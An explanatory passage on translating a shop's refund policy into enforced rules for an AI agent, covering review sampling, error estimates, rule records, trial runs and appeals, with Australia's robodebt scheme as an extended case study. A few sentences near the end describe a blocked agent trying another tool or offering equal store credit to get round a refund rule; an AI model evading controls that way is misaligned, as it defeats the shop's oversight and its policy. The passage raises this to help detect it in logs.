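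Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. This was true of the back-translation check, which missed most of the conditions that had actually disappeared. The shop should therefore plant the kinds of mistakes that translators make, including dropped conditions and dates counted from the wrong day. If reviewers found only half of the real errors instead of 70%, the seven they found would leave another seven undetected.

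Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop the rules from going live. One of the law students in the bankruptcy experiment noticed a skipped question, but the team left the tool as it was. In the shop, the clerk's rejection should block the release until the translator fixes the rule or the manager decides the clerk is mistaken. The record should name whoever made that decision. The manager shouldn't reward the clerk for approving quickly, since that would encourage the habit the review is meant to prevent.

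### Estimating how many errors remain

Suppose the clerk checks 300 requests, picked at random from those the shop normally receives, and the constraints decide all of them correctly. If the constraints were wrong on a share *p* of requests, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that the result leaves plausible:

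```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05        p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = about 1%
```

The shop can then say with 95% confidence that the constraints give the wrong decision on no more than about 1% of requests. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives this limit approximately. The limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, and only if the clerk's own decisions are right.

A translation with an error rate below 1% can still be missing an entire exception. Suppose only one request in 500 is late because of a fault by the shop, its courier or the manufacturer. A random sample of 300 requests then has a 55% chance of including no such request (0.998^300 ≈ 0.55), in which case it would not reveal that the translator had left out the exception.

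The clerk should therefore also sample by clause, for example choosing ten requests for each of the six requirements and making sure that every exception appears. If the translation lacks the exception for the shop's faults, a single late request involving such a fault will reveal it. Random requests within a clause are less likely to reveal an error that affects only a few of them. If a rule is wrong for one in ten of the requests its clause covers, ten random requests will miss the error 35% of the time, so the clerk should also include requests from day 90, day 91 and a customer of exactly three years.

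A sample by clause gives rare exceptions far more weight than they have in the shop's daily business, so the clerk can't read the overall error rate directly from it. If an exception applies to one request in 500, and the constraints get two out of ten of those requests wrong, the error affects about one request in 2,500, though it may still matter a great deal to those customers. The shop needs the random sample to estimate how often its constraints fail, and the sample by clause to find out under which clauses they fail.

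Two reviewers can also estimate how many errors they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors in a large set of rules, the other finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the 15 they found imply a total of 25:

```
estimated total = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25
found so far    = 20 + 15 - 12 = 23
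remaining       = 25 - 23      = 2
```

Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. With numbers this small, the estimate can easily be a few errors too high or too low. Both reviewers also need the same written definition of an error. If one counts a slightly too general resource name as an error and the other doesn't, the number of shared errors will be too low and the estimated total too high.

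The calculation works only if each reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it. Suppose the rules contain ten more errors that neither reviewer can see, because both learned the job from the same person and misread "in a month" in the same way. Their lists would still contain 20 and 15 errors with 12 in common, so the estimate would still be two remaining errors when there are really 12. The tendency to call rules valid could have the same effect, since reviewers who share it may overlook the same subtle faults.

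Reviewers who divide the work cause the opposite problem. If one concentrates on dates and the other on amounts, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be much too high. Both should check all the rules, and they should not discuss them until both have handed in their lists. It also helps if they know different parts of the business. A refund clerk and a bookkeeper are less likely to share a misreading than two clerks who trained together, and the bookkeeper may know that "in a month" means any 30 days.

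## Enforcing the constraint and correcting it in use

The staff who handle complaints after the shop switches its rules on will often have had no part in the translation. They can see in the gateway's log that the 90-day rule blocked a payment, but not why the days run from delivery or whether anyone meant to refuse this customer. Each constraint therefore needs a record explaining where it came from.

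### The record kept with each rule

For requirement 3, the refusal of late refunds, the record might look like this:

```
rule:         late-refund, version 1
source:       "After 90 days refuse, unless the fault was ours"
reading:      days run from delivery; "ours" includes courier and manufacturer
rejected:     days from the order date; faults of the shop's own staff only
exceptions:   customers of 3+ years and suspicious claims go to a manager
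left out:     signs of fraud other than the two listed (the agent judges these)
fields:       delivery date and fault, from courier and shop records
drafted by:   language model
checked by:   senior clerk
approved by:  shop manager, November 6
```

Without the "reading" and "rejected" lines, an engineer who sees the gateway pay for a courier's damage on day 100 might think the rule is too loose and tighten it by mistake. Nothing in the code corresponds to the "left out" line, so nobody could recover it by reading the rule.

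The shop should store the record in the same file as the rule and log the rule's version with every decision. If the manager changes the rule in January and a customer then complains about a December refusal, someone will need to look at the December version.

### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme enforced a bad translation for about four years. Officials chose the rule and conventional software applied it, with no language model involved.

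Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned in each fortnight. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length the Royal Commission's overview, which explains that this test was meant to help people in any fortnight when they earned little or nothing.

The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Staff used to investigate discrepancies themselves. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient first and then the employer if that didn't settle the matter. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* quotes a description of staff asking employers for a person's fortnightly earnings. Staff seldom averaged a person's income over a longer period, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission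 report* (2023), and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady.

Under robodebt, the department set out to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly online. It asked each recipient to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then treated any benefit that was too high for the averaged income as a debt. Many people confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, and nobody had warned them that the system would average it.

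Department staff no longer had to examine the file or contact the employer. Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The scheme also added a 10% penalty to debts.

### What averaging does to uneven earnings

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. Their employer reports $26,000 for the year, so averaging gives $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also a simplified benefit of $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

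| Per fortnight | First 13 | Last 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on actual income | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $200 | $200 |
| Benefit claimed and paid | $0 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $400 |

This person received $7,800 while out of work, exactly what the law allowed. Averaging treats $5,200 of it as a debt, and the penalty raises the amount demanded to $5,720.

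Averaging allows the person $200 a fortnight in the first half, but crediting them with that would still leave a false debt of $2,600. The benefit can't fall below zero, so much of the income in the first half has no effect on it. Averaging moves some of that income into the second half, where it reduces the benefit.

A second person might earn $1,000 every fortnight, claim the benefit only in the second half of the year, and wrongly declare no income. That person really would be overpaid $5,200. But both people have the same annual total and the same declarations, so no rule that uses only these fields can tell them apart. Officers used to supply the missing field, fortnightly pay, by asking employers for it.

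Averaging works only for people with steady pay, like the second person. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission writes on Austaxpolicy that steady pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Students are especially unlikely to have it, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### The warnings and the end of the scheme

The departments had evidence of the fault before the scheme began. The commission's overview and the summary by the Attorney-General's Department describe these warnings, among others:

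| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials removed averaging from the description that went to Cabinet |
| 2014 | Just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand | Development continued |
| 2015 | About 60% of the 2,600 people in a pilot didn't respond | A manager stopped the written briefing to the department's head |
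| March 2017 | A tribunal found that averaging didn't provide enough evidence of a debt | The department neither appealed nor changed its method |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said the practice was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalized or acted on it |

The 95% figure includes differences of any size, so it doesn't show how wrong a typical debt was. It was still a strong reason to stop and investigate.

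An outside check failed too. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme's rules accurately captured the law. The Royal Commission found that the two departments responsible had misled the Ombudsman's office, partly by giving a false account of how they had dealt with the 2014 legal advice. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

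Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. In September, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government settled the second case and, on November 19, announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

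The court's approval of a new class-action settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), gives the latest official totals. The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 of them. It later refunded or canceled the debts. An earlier settlement added about $112 million in payments, and the new one adds as much as $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the last group of payments, for claims that need individual assessment, should start in mid-2028. Some of the harm cannot be repaired: Beach refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide.

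Several people had noticed the translation error in Robodebt, but others kept it from those who could have stopped the scheme. A record like the shop's would not have prevented this if the same officials had controlled it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the assumptions and data behind such measures, and make the rules of automated systems available to independent experts. The second recommendation matters more as a protection, because a team can leave an awkward fact out of its own documents.

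### Signs of a bad translation

Repeated appeals that succeed for the same reason suggest that the rule itself is wrong. Tribunal members repeatedly set aside robodebts because averaging could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept using the rule. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so outsiders could not easily see the pattern. The commission recommended publishing the significant ones and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention.

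Appeals also drew attention to apportionment, a different method of dividing up income. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023) describes how concern arose after the tribunal sent some debts back for recalculation.

Counting appeals without checking how many succeed can be misleading. Suppose that in one month 20 customers appeal refusals under the shop's 90-day rule, and the manager reverses 15 of them. Another 20 customers appeal refusals under the other rules, and the manager reverses only two. The number of appeals is the same, but 75% of appeals against the 90-day rule succeed, compared with 10% of appeals against the other rules.

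Those 15 reversals mean that at least 7.5% of the rule's 200 refusals were wrong. The true share may be much higher, because many people never appeal. Robodebt, for example, sent letters to old addresses and averaged people's income when they didn't reply. The shop should check some refusals that nobody challenged, and some payments as well.

Logged overrides and blocked actions can reveal a problem before customers complain. If managers approve nearly every late request involving a certain courier, the fault field may be missing that courier's reports. If the agent often responds to a blocked refund by offering store credit of the same value, either the agent is evading a sound rule or the rule is blocking something the shop would allow. Someone has to read the logged cases to find out which.

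Another warning sign is a fallback that the system uses most of the time. Officials defended averaging as a "last resort", but by late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging, according to the commission's overview.

Some requests fit no rule. For example, a lost parcel has no delivery date, so the 90-day limit never starts. Whether the gateway pays or refuses then depends on how its software treats a missing value, which nobody at the shop decided. The gateway should log such cases separately from refusals under a rule and send them to a person, because they show where the instruction or the data is incomplete.

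### Trial runs and appeals

By running a trial, the shop can find many of these problems before its rules affect anyone. The gateway evaluates each real request and logs what it would have done, while staff continue to decide. This tests the rules on current cases, in addition to the checks the shop made before launch. The staff's decisions must stay in force during the trial, because otherwise the agent could pay refunds without limit.

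Suppose the rules disagree with the staff on 30 of 1,000 requests. The manager reviews those 30 and finds that the rules were wrong in 22 and the staff in eight. The manager can then sort the 22 errors by clause. The manager should also read some of the 970 cases where the rules and staff agreed, because both can be wrong.

A trial without enforcement can't show how people and agents will react to being blocked. A blocked agent may try another tool, and a customer may split one claim into several. After the trial, the shop should therefore enforce the rules on a small share of requests first. Robodebt's online system went from a limited release with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week before anyone had properly evaluated the 2015 pilot.

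The shop also needs to decide in advance which results would delay the launch and who will make that decision. Otherwise the people under pressure to launch can explain away a bad result, as they could with the 95% in 2014.

Even a well-tested rule will sometimes wrongly refuse someone, who then needs to reach a person with the authority to apply the original instruction. A clerk who can only rerun the rule will get the same answer. According to a whistleblower's account in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, Robodebt staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. To push people online, the department also left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters, and its debt notices didn't explain how the debt was calculated.

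When the shop refuses a customer, it should tell them the rule and the facts it relied on, such as "delivered on August 3, no fault recorded", and how to reach the manager. A customer with a photo of the broken item can then see which fact to dispute. The manager reads the instruction and the rule's record, decides the case, and notes whether the problem came from the rule, the data or an unusual situation. If the rule was wrong, the shop should also look for other customers it refused for the same reason, including those who never appealed.

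While an appeal is open, the system should avoid doing anything that is hard to undo. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows collection.

### Changing the rules

Suppose the manager extends the refund limit from 90 to 120 days. An engineer changes the number in the refusal rule but overlooks the rule for requirement 4, which sends late requests from customers of three years or more to a manager. On day 100, a new customer gets a refund immediately, while a customer of ten years must wait for approval. The engineer should therefore use the records to find every rule that depends on the changed clause, and test them all together.

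Some of the old test cases also need new expected answers. A request from a new customer on day 95 used to be refused and should now be paid, but a request with an altered receipt should still go to a manager. If the engineer copies the new rules' output into the tests instead of asking the clerk or the manager, the tests will pass even if the rules are wrong. If the rules are written in Cedar, a program can also look for any request outside days 91 to 120 that the old and new rules treat differently. If it finds one, the edit changed something the manager didn't ask for.

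A rule can become wrong even if nobody edits it. If the courier starts recording parcels as delivered when they reach a pickup point, the 90 days will begin before customers have their goods. The shop should also retest a rule when the source or meaning of one of its fields changes.

Language models can also propose revisions, as AWS Greenlight does from an agent's recent activity. People need to review these proposals because a log of decisions doesn't show what the people making them intended. Suppose managers approved 48 of the last 50 late requests for less than $50, and a model proposes paying all such requests automatically. The log would look the same whether the managers wanted a more generous rule, checked each claim carefully and found 48 good ones, or were too busy to check any.

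The current rules can also affect what appears in the logs. If customers learn that the shop refuses late claims, fewer will make them, which could lead a model to treat the exception for the shop's own faults as rarely needed.

People make the same mistake when they treat past practice as a rule. The Attorney-General's Department reports that two officials who developed robodebt defended averaging by saying it had "always been used". Staff had used it, but usually after the recipient agreed that their pay was steady. A model given only the past calculations could easily propose averaging without that condition.

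The reviewer should check which words of the instruction support a proposed change, and look at real requests whose outcomes it would alter. If no words support the change, the model has proposed a new policy. The manager can still adopt that policy, but should first state it as an instruction so that the shop can settle its meaning and test it like any other.
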